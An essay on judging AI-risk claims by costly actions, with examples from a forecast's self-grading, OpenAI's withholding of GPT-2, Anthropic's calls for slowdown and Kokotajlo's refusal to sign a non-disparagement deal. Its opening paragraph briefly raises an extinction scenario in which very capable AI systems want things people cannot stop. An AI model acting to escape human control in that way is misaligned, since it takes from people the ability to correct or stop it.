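Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their own work, and their story didn't give a probability for each event, so it has no Brier score to compare with other forecasters'. A good grade for 2025 would also be weak evidence for the extinction ending, which depends on claims about what very capable AI systems would want and whether people could stop them. Nothing that happened in 2025 tested those claims.

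### Actions that cost something

Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, but a company may lose money if it pauses training or shelves a finished model. Such an action is therefore better evidence of its executives' sincerity than a speech is, but it is much weaker evidence for their claim than for their sincerity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives come to see 70% of dangerous models as dangerous, along with 40% of safe ones. They shelve half of the models they think are dangerous and, for other reasons, a tenth of the rest. This means they shelve 38% of dangerous models and 26% of safe ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If half of all models are dangerous, a reader who hears that a model was shelved should be 86% confident that the executives sincerely think it is dangerous, but only 59% confident that it is dangerous.

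In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Some critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear had some basis, since Max Weiss used GPT-2 that year to write fake comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme. But outsiders could learn more from OpenAI's caution about what OpenAI thought than about how much harm the model would do.

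Readers should also ask how much a company gave up by acting as it did. A company can keep a model from the public and still use it, and The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the whole industry to slow down while METR was working there. He may have meant it, since a company can want everyone to slow down without being willing to do so alone. But Anthropic gave up little by his making the call, and an industry-wide slowdown could also protect its position.

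When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he wanted to be free to speak about the company's conduct, but it doesn't make his predictions of when human control will end more accurate.

People who offer reassurance about AI can also take costly actions to support their claims. A developer that calls its model safe could agree to pay, without limit, for any serious harm the model causes. Few would agree to that if they privately expected a disaster. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the promise would mean least for the largest disasters. Executives who made it in good faith could also be wrong about the model's safety.
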